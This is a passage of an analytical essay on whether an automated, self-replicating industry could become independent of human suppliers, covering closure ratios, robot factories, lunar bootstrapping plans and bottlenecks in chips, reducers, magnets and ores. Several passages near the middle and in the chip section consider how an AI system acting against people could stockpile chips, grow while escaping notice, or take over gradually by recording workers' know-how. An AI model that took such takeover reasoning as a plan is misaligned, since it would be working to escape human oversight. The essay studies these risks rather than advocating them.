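Finally, the team proposed building up to closure in four stages. First, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would have to build another copy to show that it had inherited the ability. Second, the robot would assemble other products. Third, it would receive only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and would have to make the parts and the machines that make the parts. Fourth, it would receive only soil and ore. The team expected each of the last two stages to be much harder than those before it,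 which seems right because the first two avoid nearly all the closure problems.

### The 90–96% estimates

Discussions of self-replicating factories often cite studies from around 1980 that found 90–96% closure to be attainable. Freitas and Merkle say in one chapter that these figures come from "nonreplicating manufacturing applications", so it would be a mistake to read them as the share of a factory that the factory could make. Elsewhere, however, Freitas and Merkle describe the figures as shares of factory mass.

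The original work mostly concerned satellites. *Off Planet Industry* (Smith, 1980) describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of a space factory that would turn lunar materials into one solar power satellite a year, weighing about 100,000 tons. Some 4,400 tons of the factory's output would come from Earth, and workers would add another 3,400 tons of Earth-made components during final assembly, so roughly 90% of the satellite would be lunar. As at River Rouge, this percentage describes the product, not the factory. The main imports would be parts for voltage converters and for klystrons, the tubes that generate the satellite's microwave beam. The factory would have a crew of 440.

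*1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) likewise applies the 90–96% range to the mass of a satellite, but it also includes a workshop's plan for a factory that copies itself. A 37-ton installation on the Moon would copy itself in 90 days, making 33 tons of the copy and importing about 4 tons of "specialized or labor-intensive" components, which is closure of about 89% by mass. According to *Space Solar Power Review Vol 13 Num 1&2*, the plan that the Space Studies Institute published after its workshops assumed that 10% of each copy would come from Earth. This assumption is useful for planning shipments, but it isn't evidence that machines could make the other 90%.

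### What the missing few percent cost

Even so, it is worth asking what 96% closure would mean if someone achieved it. Each new 100-ton copy would need 4 tons of vitamin parts from outside. After *n* doublings, one seed has become 2ⁿ factories, of which 2ⁿ − 1 are new. If M is the mass of one factory, the total that must come from outside is:

(1 − C) × M × (2ⁿ − 1)

Ten doublings give 1,023 new factories, which need 4,092 tons of material from outside, or 10,230 tons at 90% closure. *Space Solar Power Review Vol 12 Num 3&4* does the same calculation for a smaller lunar plant, where 127 copies, each needing 2.5 tons from Earth, require 317.5 tons in total.

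This would still be very worthwhile on the Moon, because every imported ton would yield 25 tons of factory. But an industry with partial closure can grow exponentially only while its suppliers' deliveries grow at the same rate. In the ten-doubling example, the last doubling alone requires 2,048 tons of imports, half of the total.

Suppose deliveries of vitamin parts stay fixed at 40 tons a year. At 96% closure, that is enough for 1,000 tons of new factory a year, however large the industry already is. But vitamin parts also wear out. If they last five years, 40 tons a year can keep only 200 tons of them in service, which is enough for an industry of 5,000 tons. At that size, every delivery would go to replacements and growth would stop. The industry could grow further only by raising its closure, finding vitamin parts that last longer or getting more of them from outside. People who controlled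 the supply could therefore limit such an industry by refusing to increase deliveries, without cutting them off.

The early studies measured closure by mass because their aim was to reduce launch mass. This measure treats all missing tons as roughly equivalent, which is reasonable when the main cost is transport. But mass is a poor guide to how hard a part is to make, and the mismatch is greatest for chips.

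If the missing 4% consists of chips, the other 96 tons cannot run without them, and making them takes far more than another 4 tons of machinery. Freitas and Merkle quote George Friedman's observation that producing a few ounces of microchips requires many tons of equipment, and they put the ratio of equipment to product at about 35,000 to 1 by mass. Ellery considers a modern chip foundry "totally infeasible" as part of a self-replicating system and looks for simpler electronics instead.

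Adding the missing equipment can even lower the closure ratio. If the designers of the 100-ton factory add a 1,000-ton chip plant, the factory can make its own chips, but it may be able to make only half of the chip plant. It could then produce 600 of its 1,100 tons, so closure by mass would fall from 96% to about 55%, although the factory could make more than before. Counting parts or their value would give different percentages, so a closure ratio means little unless its author says which measure it uses and which parts are missing.

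Because chips are a small share of a factory's mass, a system that cannot make them could easily stockpile them. If chips were 0.1% of a factory's mass and the factory made everything else itself, ten doublings from a 100-ton seed would take about 102 tons of chips. An industry that had collected these in advance could keep doubling for some time after its supplier stopped delivering.

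## What real machines and engineering designs have achieved

Nobody has built a machine system with full closure. Engineers have built a printer that makes some of its own parts, robots that assemble other robots, and factories in which robots do much of the work of making robots. In every case, people or outside suppliers did the rest. Designs for industry on the Moon go much further, but they have not been built.

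### A printer that makes some of its parts

The RepRap, short for "replicating rapid prototyper", is a desktop 3D printer that anyone can build from free plans. It lays down melted plastic in thin layers and can print the plastic parts of another RepRap. Its developers have estimated that it can make about half of its own parts by number, not counting nuts, bolts and other fasteners.

That figure overstates how close the printer is to copying itself, because a count of parts gives a plastic bracket the same weight as a motor. Ellery points out that the plastic parts are the simplest structural ones. To copy itself fully, the printer would also have to make its threaded rods, fastenings, motors, sensors and control electronics. It would need a robotic hand to assemble the parts, vehicles to find and dig up raw materials, and a power supply. At present a person buys the missing parts, puts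 the new printer together and feeds it plastic from a chemical plant.

### Robots that assemble robots

Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University worked on assembly in a NASA-funded study that ended in 2004. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group demonstrated robots that assemble exact working copies of themselves from pre-assembled subsystems. The robots made none of the parts.

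In a related experiment, the group used a robot arm and a conveyor belt to copy a simple control circuit, built from transistors set in Lego blocks, along with the code that ran it. The belt fed the code to a reader one line at a time. The circuit turned each line into one of seven movements, and the arm fetched pieces from three feeders and put them in place. The belt carrying the code works much like von Neumann's tape, but the system did not copy the arm or the belt itself.

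Amira Abdel-Rahman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described a more flexible system in 2022. It uses small, standard lattice blocks that can carry power and data. A robot made from a string of these blocks crawls like an inchworm over the structure it is building and adds more blocks. The same blocks can become part of the structure, another robot or a larger robot, so the number and size of the robots can grow with the job. People still have to supply the blocks, including their motors and electronics.

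All these machines start with the supply of finished parts that von Neumann assumed, so they carry out only the last stage of their own production.

### Factories that make robots

Ford's River Rouge complex made nearly every part of its cars from raw materials, but it did not make its own equipment. At its height in the 1930s, it needed more than 100,000 workers.

FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine-tool controls, comes closer to a factory that copies its own equipment. In 1980 it was planning a plant near Mount Fuji where robots would help make robots, with about 100 workers. Machines would cut parts around the clock, and people would do much of the assembly.

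Machines have since taken over more of the work. According to FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, the company's machining plants can run unattended for long periods, including nights and weekends. Robots do all the assembly and testing of servo amplifiers, the units that power a robot's motors. People still work beside robots to assemble spindles and the heavy parts of some machine tools. FANUC says that finished robots travel automatically to a test area, but doesn't say who or what assembles them.

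GE's *more robots more jobs* describes a visit to FANUC's site, where more than 2,700 robots worked in 20 factories. A crowd of visitors turned to look at a single worker, apparently there to clean or lubricate the machines, because seeing a person there was so unusual. GE ran a joint venture with FANUC for many years, so it is not an entirely independent source.

FANUC also uses some of the machines it makes to build more machines, which River Rouge did not do. Its injection-moulding machines produce plastic parts for its motors and controllers, and its robots tend the machine tools that cut parts for both robots and moulding machines. But FANUC does not mine metal or make chips, and it publishes no closure ratio.

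### Humanoids on humanoid production lines

Several companies now have humanoid robots working in the factories that make them. The Chinese company UBTECH uses the slogan "robots building robots" for its plant in Liuzhou, which opened in September 2026 with a planned capacity of 10,000 humanoids a year. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), UBTECH's humanoids work alongside human staff, stacking and unstacking pallets and loading and carrying goods.

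Final assembly relies on other equipment. *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (曹, 2026) lists robot arms designed to work near people, power-assisted handling devices, driverless carts and rotating workbenches. *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the robots as assisting with manufacturing, testing and storage. These reports draw heavily on the company's own announcement, so they only weakly confirm it. Even so, the specific jobs they describe for humanoids are warehouse jobs. According to MERICS, a German institute that studies China, UBTECH said in January 2026 that its latest Walker S2 robots were at most half as efficient as human workers.

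1X, a company founded in Norway, opened a factory in California in April 2026. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) uses the phrase "Robots Building Robots", but the work it describes is stocking parts for human technicians and basic warehouse tasks. The factory does not yet use 1X's Neo robots to build more Neos, according to Humanoid.guide's *1X opens California factory, aims for 10,000 Neo humanoid units*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. The company's founder called having Neos build Neos a long-term goal. More than 200 people work at the factory, and Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reported that people still do most of the critical assembly.

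1X's purpose-built factory equipment is more impressive than its humanoid robots. The equipment winds copper wire into coils, forms motor cores from electrical steel and produces finished motors. The factory had made 17,000 motors by the end of April. 1X must still buy the Nvidia computer in each robot.

Another American company, Figure, planned to have its humanoids do repetitive production tasks at its BotQ factory as early as 2025, according to heise's *Figure AI builds BotQ factory for mass production of humanoid robots*. In April 2026 Figure reported that the factory could build a robot an hour, using more than 150 workstations and parts from hundreds of suppliers. Figure did not mention humanoid workers in its description of the line.

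Figure sped up production partly by moulding and casting parts that it used to machine. Figure's *BotQ* reports that parts that once took more than a week to make now take less than 20 seconds. This speeds up copying, but it makes closure harder because a self-sufficient factory would also have to make the complex steel moulds.

XPeng said it had automated more than 80% of the core processes on its Chinese humanoid robot production line, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026). *Automated humanoids production line in place* (Qiu, 2026) gives a figure of 92% of "key processes" for a line in Foshan, China. These percentages depend on which processes the company counts as important and leave out the mines, refineries and chip factories that supply the line, so they are not closure ratios. XPeng's first robots will mostly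 greet customers, guide visitors, carry out inspections and handle small items, so they won't be making other robots.

MERICS reports a small deal in which the American chipmaker Texas Instruments bought UBTECH's Walker S2 robots for its semiconductor plants. UBTECH uses Texas Instruments components in its robots, so if the robots became useful in those plants, they would help make parts for their successors. This suggests how a loop of robots helping to produce robots might form across an industry. So far, UBTECH's partnerships of this kind have not gone beyond pilots and tests.

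| System | What it produces | Main inputs | Human help | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepRap | Its own plastic parts | Plastic; bought motors, rods and electronics | People assemble each copy | About half, by number of parts without fasteners |
| Johns Hopkins robots | A complete robot | Pre-assembled subsystems | People supply the subsystems | All of the final assembly, none of the parts |
| MIT modular robots | Robots and structures | Ready-made blocks | People supply the blocks | Assembly only |
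| River Rouge | Cars | Ore, coal and other raw materials | More than 100,000 workers at its height | Nearly all parts of a car; no figure for the plant |
| FANUC | Robots, motors and some machine tools | Metal, chips and other supplies | Some assembly and upkeep | No published figure |
| Humanoid lines in 2026 | Humanoid robots | Materials, chips and suppliers' parts | Staff work beside the machines; more than 200 at 1X | No published figure |

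### Motors and electronics from lunar materials

Ellery's research programme tries to fill the largest gaps in the RepRap using materials found on the Moon. It starts with electric motors, because printers, lathes, pumps and digging machines all need them.

The first prototype used wires of Nitinol, an alloy that contracts when heated, to turn a rotor. Its printed plastic parts were rough, and the friction hampered the motor. A second version in aluminium and steel worked and produced plenty of turning force, but the wires had to heat and cool on every cycle, which limited the motor to about one cycle per second. The team dropped a third design, based on quartz "fingers" that move when electrified, because quartz is too brittle.

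The team then turned to a conventional motor, whose core consists of thin layers of steel with insulation between them to block stray currents. To save money, it printed the steel layers as one piece, joined by small struts that let stray currents flow through the core. The design still requires someone or something to wind wire around a bobbin, fit the bobbin over the core and assemble the motor. Ellery sees no fundamental obstacle to printing a motor, but he expects the work to take a long time.

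He also argues that a system able to print a complete motor, with its sensors and control electronics, could print almost any machine. That seems too strong, because a lathe also needs accurate bearings, and a furnace needs a lining that withstands the heat.

The electronics are further from completion. Ellery rules out a modern chip factory, which he says costs around $10 billion and uses about 30 physical and chemical processes. He instead considers resistors, capacitors and coils that a machine might print, though his team had not yet printed such circuits when he wrote in 2016. For computing, he considers mechanical devices, electromagnetic relays and vacuum tubes. Chirikjian's group chose relays and tubes for its lunar robots.

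Such parts could control a digging machine, but they could not practically run a modern AI model, since today's AI chips each contain tens of billions of transistors. A replicator of this design might copy all its machinery but still need outside chips to run the AI that directs it.

### A lunar industry that starts out unable to copy itself

The most developed recent plan postpones making chips. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes landing a first set of machines weighing about 7.7 tons: five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. Together the printers can make 4 kilograms of parts an hour.

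The designers chose this set, which cannot copy itself, because one that could make its own electronics would need heavy, specialised equipment. That equipment would cost too much to launch and would take up much of the young industry's capacity. The smaller set makes cruder machines from lunar metal, while Earth supplies whatever they still lack. Each generation makes a more capable one, roughly repeating the technical development since the 1700s with the answers already known.

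| Generation | Mass of a machine, compared with the first set | Source of electronics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Earth |
| 2 and 2.5 | 2.5 times | Earth, apart from simple components in the later stage |
| 3 | 1.5 times | 90% made on the Moon; chips from Earth |
| 4 | 1 | 95% made on the Moon |
| 5 | 1 | 99% made on the Moon, including basic chips |
| 6 | 1 | 100% made on the Moon |

The second generation is heavier than the first because poor alloys require thicker parts. The percentages cover only electronics and are presumably by mass, since the model tracks mass.

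At first, operators on Earth do much of the work by steering the robots. Because signals are delayed by about 2.5 seconds, the operators work in a virtual model of the site, and the robots then imitate their actions. The robots gradually take over, reaching nearly full autonomy only in the sixth generation. The cost estimate excludes the operators' wages and the cost of developing the technology.

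The fastest version takes two years per generation and needs a total of 41 tons of equipment landed from Earth. The industry ends with about 40,000 tons of machines and as many as 100,000 humanoid robots. In a slower version, the machines run at half their maximum rate and the industry stays near 100 tons until it can make everything itself. This version needs only 12 tons landed from Earth, but the industry ends with 156 tons of machines and 60 humanoids, about eight years behind the fastest version.

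The comparison shows why making chips locally matters. In the first set, electronics weigh about 390 kilograms, or 5% of the total. If a 40,000-ton industry had to import the same share from Earth, the shipments would total about 2,000 tons, nearly 50 times what the fast plan lands. Chips alone would weigh far less, but Metzger and colleagues find that even these would become too expensive to launch within a few decades. Growth would then slow to the rate that launches could support.

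The plan's weakest point is that its closure percentages are targets the modellers entered, not results from the model. The model works with whole machines. It does not list the parts of a lithography machine, which prints circuits onto chips, or show how a lunar workshop would make them. Metzger and colleagues expect that, after a couple more decades of progress, robots will build such machines on the Moon "as easily as human workers build them on Earth". They call their assessment very rough.

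The timetable also depends on printing speed. In the model, each printer makes 0.5 kilograms of parts an hour, but commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15. At that speed, a generation could take ten years. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting the parts, which could raise output to 1 kilogram an hour.

Less sunlight would also shrink the industry. If the machines have power 40% of the time instead of 70%, it ends up more than ten times smaller, because each generation produces only about 57% as much and the loss compounds over five rounds of copying (0.57⁵ ≈ 0.06).

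### The smallest self-sufficient industry

Machines have assembled copies of themselves from parts that someone supplied. Only whole economies, with people in them, have produced every part from raw materials, including the parts of the equipment that makes the parts. No smaller system has reached this full closure, and FANUC is probably the most advanced partial case among these examples.

The smallest possible self-sufficient machine industry therefore lies somewhere in the enormous range between the lunar designs and the present world economy, or below that range if some much simpler technology turns out to work. In 1981, Freitas and Zachary called the minimum size unknown, and the later designs have not settled it.

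The published masses are less consistent than they look. Chirikjian's group proposed launching 5 to 10 tons, but this covered only two robots, a small furnace, moulds, mirrors and solar panels, which people would operate remotely to build a factory covering about a square kilometre. The 7.7 tons in the plan by Metzger and colleagues also covers only the initial equipment, and deliveries would continue for years.

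Metzger and colleagues note that their slower industry levels off near 100 tons, the same mass as the NASA team's seed, and take this as a sign that the order of magnitude is right. The agreement is weak evidence, because the 100-ton level depends on the production rate they chose and neither design includes a complete parts list. A complete list could include equipment much heavier than everything else in the factory.

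The industry's minimum size also depends on what control and computing hardware it has to make. An industry that controlled its machines with relays might be quite small, but one that had to replace the chips used by advanced AI would need much more equipment, unless its AI systems could run on far simpler hardware.

### What changes on Earth

Closure matters in the lunar designs because sending things to the Moon is so expensive. Ellery assumes a cost of $2 million per kilogram, so a one-ton seed would cost $2 billion to deliver. If it made 1,000 copies of itself, the delivery cost would fall to $2,000 per kilogram of machinery. On Earth, a factory can have a motor delivered for a few dollars, so replication would save far less.

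RepRap owners buy motors because it is cheaper than making them, and robot companies buy chips for the same reason. Few businesses have had any incentive to find out how much closure they could achieve, so the absence of fully closed machines is only weak evidence that they can't be built. But the same lack of incentive means that nobody has tested the hardest steps, so past work gives little reason to be confident that they would go smoothly.

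Earth is an easier place to start than the Moon in several ways. Neodymium, which is used in the strongest motor magnets, is so scarce in lunar soil that Ellery designs his motors without it, but a factory on Earth can order the magnets. AI systems could also start with existing factories and salvaged parts, so the minimum size of a closed industry would matter mainly if outside supplies stopped.

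The lunar plans assume empty land and a friendly supplier that sends chips, designs and skilled operators for as long as the industry needs them. An AI system acting against people on Earth could not count on any of this. It would need to reach closure while people were still cooperating, or stockpile enough beforehand to reach it later.

It could also follow the slower lunar plan and stay small until it could make its own chips. It would need fewer parts from outside, but people would have more time to notice what it was doing and stop it while it was still small.

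## Chips, precision parts and ores

If people stopped supplying an automated industry, it would need its own source of chips, gearboxes, magnets and metals. A shortage of any of these could delay copying or prevent it. An industry that can make gearboxes but has too few gearbox factories is delayed while it builds more, whereas one that cannot make chips at all stops growing when its stockpile runs out. Chips are the most likely of these inputs to prevent copying.

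### From quartz to chip

Making an AI chip takes four broad stages:

1. **Silicon:** miners dig up quartz, and furnaces and chemical plants turn it into extremely pure silicon.
2. **Wafers:** factories melt the silicon, grow it into large crystals and slice these into thin discs, or wafers.
3. **Circuits:** a fab, or chip factory, builds circuits on each wafer in thousands of steps. One of the most demanding is lithography, which uses light to print the circuit patterns.
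4. **Packaging:** other plants cut the wafers into chips, test them and mount them on a base with memory and electrical connections.

Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) describes chipmaking as the most precise kind of manufacturing. The third stage has very few suppliers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns. In 2023 the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, reported that only TSMC, Samsung and Intel had factories that could make logic chips, the kind that do calculations, below the 10-nanometre class at commercial scale.

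*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer at one of Samsung's American fabs, describes the delays in chipmaking. An EUV machine costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tons. ASML ships around 65 a year, and buyers wait 12–18 months. A cutting-edge fab costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build. After that, engineers have historically needed another one to two years to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. They cannot do this by calculation alone, because a change in step 50 might cause defects in step 350, and a wafer can take months to pass through the fab.

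ASML already cannot keep up with demand. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the company's planned capacity falls short of what customers want in both 2027 and 2028. ASML planned to add 30% in 2027 and possibly another 30% in 2028, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Some customers are eager to secure orders for 2030, according to *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026). At 30% a year, ASML's capacity would take about 2.6 years to double, compared with about one year for the robot economy in the AI 2027 scenario.

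Recent figures support George Friedman's point that chips need far more equipment than their weight suggests. An item on Longport, an investment platform, estimates that the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre take about 231,000 wafers and 3.5 EUV machines, presumably working for a year. A wafer weighs about 125 grams, so 630 tons of EUV machines would help to produce about 29 tons of wafers. At that rate, the machines would need more than 20 years to process their own weight in wafers, compared with less than a year for a car factory. This calculation leaves out every other machine in the fab.

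Freitas and Merkle give a much shorter time, 24 days, for a machine that makes one chip a minute. But that figure is right only if each chip weighs a few ounces, and a bare chip weighs a few grams at most.

### Would chips limit an automated industry?

The main argument that they would not comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The paper uses American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Critics of the estimate expect chip production to be the main obstacle to doubling every year. They doubt that extra spending can quickly scale up a complex sector with long lead times. Some accept that chips might not become the bottleneck until about the fourth doubling.

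Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the physical capital an automated economy needs, and that the economy can make up for long lead times by expanding the chip sector further in advance. In the fastest-growing economy he considers, all electronics account for 6.4% of output, up from 1.1% in the United States today, and data centres account for 0.5%.

As an example of the second answer, suppose an industry doubles every year and a fab takes three years to build. A fab started today will open in an industry eight times as large, so builders must plan for that size now. At any moment, the unfinished fabs would have seven times the capacity of the working ones. This would be crippling if fabs made up half of the industry's capital, but manageable if they made up 1%.

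Binder's answer seems right about cost, but it assumes that money can buy more of every input. By the Longport estimate, the EUV machines needed to make the chips for a $50 billion data centre cost about $1.2 billion, or just over 2% of the total, and the chips can't be made without them. If ASML's suppliers couldn't make more mirrors, a bigger budget for fabs would achieve very little. An input-output table can hide this problem because it combines many products in one sector. Binder acknowledges that he hadn't studied chips in detail and might have missed a bottleneck inside a larger sector.

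Much also depends on how many advanced chips the industry needs. Binder uses a 2020 estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith of the computing power needed to match a human brain, which implies that a server with eight AI chips can replace about 130 workers. The server draws about 12 kilowatts, so a one-gigawatt data centre could replace roughly 11 million workers. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects EUV machines to become the tightest limit by 2030. He expects them to cap new AI computing at about 200 gigawatts a year, so each year's new computing could replace about 2 billion workers.

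If so, an automated industry would run short of many other things before chips. But the top of Carlsmith's plausible range is 10,000 times the bottom. If replacing a worker takes 100 times as much computing as Binder assumes, the same 200 gigawatts would replace only about 20 million workers a year, and chips could limit growth early on. Binder agrees that a thousandfold higher computing requirement could slow growth considerably, but expects the requirement to fall fast as AI systems become more efficient. Uncertainty about how much computing it takes to replace a worker seems to matter more to the dispute than chips' share of capital.

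Production of older types of chip may also be easier to expand, because it doesn't need EUV machines. These chips can control motors, pumps and machine tools, so an industry could reserve its advanced chips for AI. It could also run AI on older chips, but the same work would take more silicon and electricity.

The Samsung engineer is much more pessimistic than Binder. The engineer guesses that even with capable humanoid robots and AI that does all office work at ten times human speed, growth in advanced chip capacity would rise only from 14% a year to about 17–18% over the next two to three years. ASML's plan to add 30% in one year with human staff suggests this may be too low, although it takes time to turn extra machines into working fabs. Building one fab also takes about two to three years, so the forecast is weak evidence of what an automated industry could do in ten.

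In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt attribute the limit on chip production to a shortage of skilled people. They think manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to bring the world's cumulative AI computing above 10³⁶ operations by 2034, although a large expansion is plausible. If they are right about the cause, AI that could do skilled work would raise the limit. The engineer thinks labour is a minor obstacle, because fabs are already automated apart from maintenance and repair, and technicians can qualify in eight weeks to two years.

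### The 2026 memory shortage

The memory shortage of 2026 is a partial test of whether money can quickly produce more chips. By March, memory costs were significantly raising smartphone and PC prices, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast. Yet TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* attributes most of the chip market's growth to higher prices and puts its growth in constant dollars at only 11%.

Very high prices have not quickly increased supply, which supports the critics' view of the first few years of an industrial explosion but is weaker evidence of a lasting limit. TechInsights says clients constantly ask whether the boom is a bubble, and a manufacturer that expects a crash has good reason not to build a fab that would open after it. AI systems planning a whole industry would not have to worry about losing their customers.

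The shortage also shows that AI can grow faster than chip production for a while by outbidding other buyers. But once AI takes half of the world's memory, taking the other half would allow only one more doubling.

### How long existing chips would last

If deliveries of new chips stopped, an AI industry would have to rely on the chips it already had. Estimates of a chip's life range from five to seven years in ordinary use to several decades with careful cooling. How long the stock lasted would also depend on how old the chips were when deliveries stopped.

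Suppose every chip lasts exactly six years and the supply of new chips is cut off. If the stock had been constant for a long time, its chips would be evenly spread in age, and half would fail within three years. If the stock had been doubling every year, most of the chips would be new, so only about 11% would fail in the first three years, and it would take about five years to lose half. A cutoff would therefore take longer to weaken a fast-growing industry than a stable one, although the industry would stop growing unless it could run more AI on the same chips.

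By the Samsung engineer's figures, building a fab and bringing its yield up takes three to six years, which is close to the five years here. But those figures apply only if someone can still supply the EUV machines.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

Having the machines might not be enough to make chips. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Cotra and Lee, discusses a thought experiment proposed by Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. In it, everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, but the machines and textbooks remain. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know very specific things, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem.

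Cotra gives two replies:

- Companies will already have trained AI systems on this knowledge, through trial and error with rewards, because automating the work is profitable.
- AI systems might become so good at learning that they could work it out from textbooks and experiments, even if they did the job badly at first.

Lee questions whether the first reply gets the incentives right. He says automating its fabs would save a company wages but might not make the fabs run much faster, and he expects that most routine tasks there are already automated. Cotra answers that the profit would come mainly from building more fabs, since TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. ASML's order book suggests she is right about demand, but it doesn't show that a lack of workers is holding fabs back, and the Samsung engineer thinks it isn't.

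Clara Collier, the discussion's moderator, raised what may be a harder problem for Cotra. Training an AI system to run a fab might pay for itself, but fabs depend on thousands of upstream products, and there is less to gain from automating each one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn these jobs together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing from the same broad training.

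The slowness of chipmaking is a problem for Cotra's second reply. If a wafer takes three months to pass through a fab, even a brilliant AI system can make only four successive attempts a year, each building on the last. It could try many settings at once on different wafers and analyse the results much faster than people do. Lee's estimate of "decades" therefore seems too long for a very capable AI, but such a system would probably still need years.

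Lee's experiment also removes all the workers at once, which fits an AI that kills everyone before it has learned to make chips. An AI that took over gradually would lose much less, because it could watch the workers, question them and record what they did.

### Robot parts and factories

Production of robot parts is easier to expand than production of chips. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but the report treats this trend as unreliable because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Production of robotic arms, at about 570,000 a year, was doubling only every eight years.

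Denain and Rivière looked for bottlenecks by dividing the world's output of each part by the number each humanoid needs. By this measure, reducers, the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints, were the scarcest. For example, factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids with six each.

| Part | Humanoids a year that current output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
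| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Lead screws and ball screws | 2,500,000 of each |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are so plentiful that they would hardly limit robot production. The ceilings in the table assume that robot makers get the world's entire supply of each part, so the practical limits are lower. The ceilings also assume that robots have simple hands. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand. If other companies adopted similar designs, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers, and suppliers may be unable to make enough of the small ones that fit in fingers.

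Still, 500,000 is about 30 times the 2025 output. Reducer makers also have time to expand, and their work is far less exacting than chipmaking, with tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and no need for clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030 in any case, and consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand for robots soars.

New robot factories would cause a delay of their own:

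| Project | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Tesla's Shanghai car factory, from groundbreaking to trial production | 8 months |
| New factory in China | 10–12 months, or 6–9 at best |
| New factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more |
| Converting an American car plant | 6–10 months |
| Cutting-edge fab | 2–4 years |

Binder thinks robots working around the clock might finish an ordinary factory in three to six months. This is a guess about robots that don't exist yet, but that pace wouldn't be vastly faster than the one Tesla's builders managed in Shanghai.

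Denain and Rivière then imagine that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, and that demand for them becomes almost unlimited. Builders would spend much of 2028 on new factories. By the end of 2030, the world could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year. Making 5–10 million a year is plausible, while anything above 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Factories for 10 million a year would have about as much floor space as 20 of Tesla's Texas plants and need 40,000–120,000 staff, which is few for the world economy.

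The estimates draw partly on wartime production. Annual growth in American fighter output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold during the Second World War. But the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with enormous government funding. The report may underestimate what an automated industry could do after its first few batches, because it assumes that ordinary human managers and workers run everything and mostly sets aside robots that build robots.

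In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's model of the American economy has more than 20 million robots about four years after full automation, and hundreds of millions after eight. He finds this early growth broadly comparable with Epoch AI's estimates, allowing for a delay while the first factories open. He also concludes that making robots is not a significant constraint compared with producing energy and raw materials. That seems plausible once robots can do the work, but in the first two or three years the number of robots would depend largely on the supply of reducers and the speed of factory construction.

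### Rare-earth magnets

Neodymium is a rare-earth element, and the neodymium magnets in motors that run hot also need another, dysprosium. Rare-earth ore is plentiful in total. Binder gives production of 390,000 tonnes in 2024 and reserves of more than 90 million tonnes, enough for over 230 years at that rate.

Rare earths occur together in fixed proportions, with very little dysprosium among them. To get one tonne of dysprosium, a miner has to process 50–100 tonnes of rare earths, most of which might not sell. Human companies struggle to do this at a profit, but an AI industry could stockpile the surplus. Binder estimates that at ten times the present scale, each tonne of dysprosium would require seven times as much mining capital.

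Most dysprosium comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar, so the immediate problem is location. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for dysprosium, six other rare earths and magnets that contain them. Such controls could seriously delay robot makers elsewhere, but they would not slow an automated industry inside China.

An industry with no dysprosium could still build motors. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths, though they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy as neodymium magnets, and some motors have no permanent magnets. These motors would be heavier or weaker, which matters a good deal in a robot arm but much less in a pump.

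### Ores

Ores are the least serious of these limits. As miners use up the best deposits they have to move more rock for each tonne of metal, which takes more equipment. Binder estimates how much more mining capital a tonne would require if the world economy were two, five or ten times its present size:

| Metal | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
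| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

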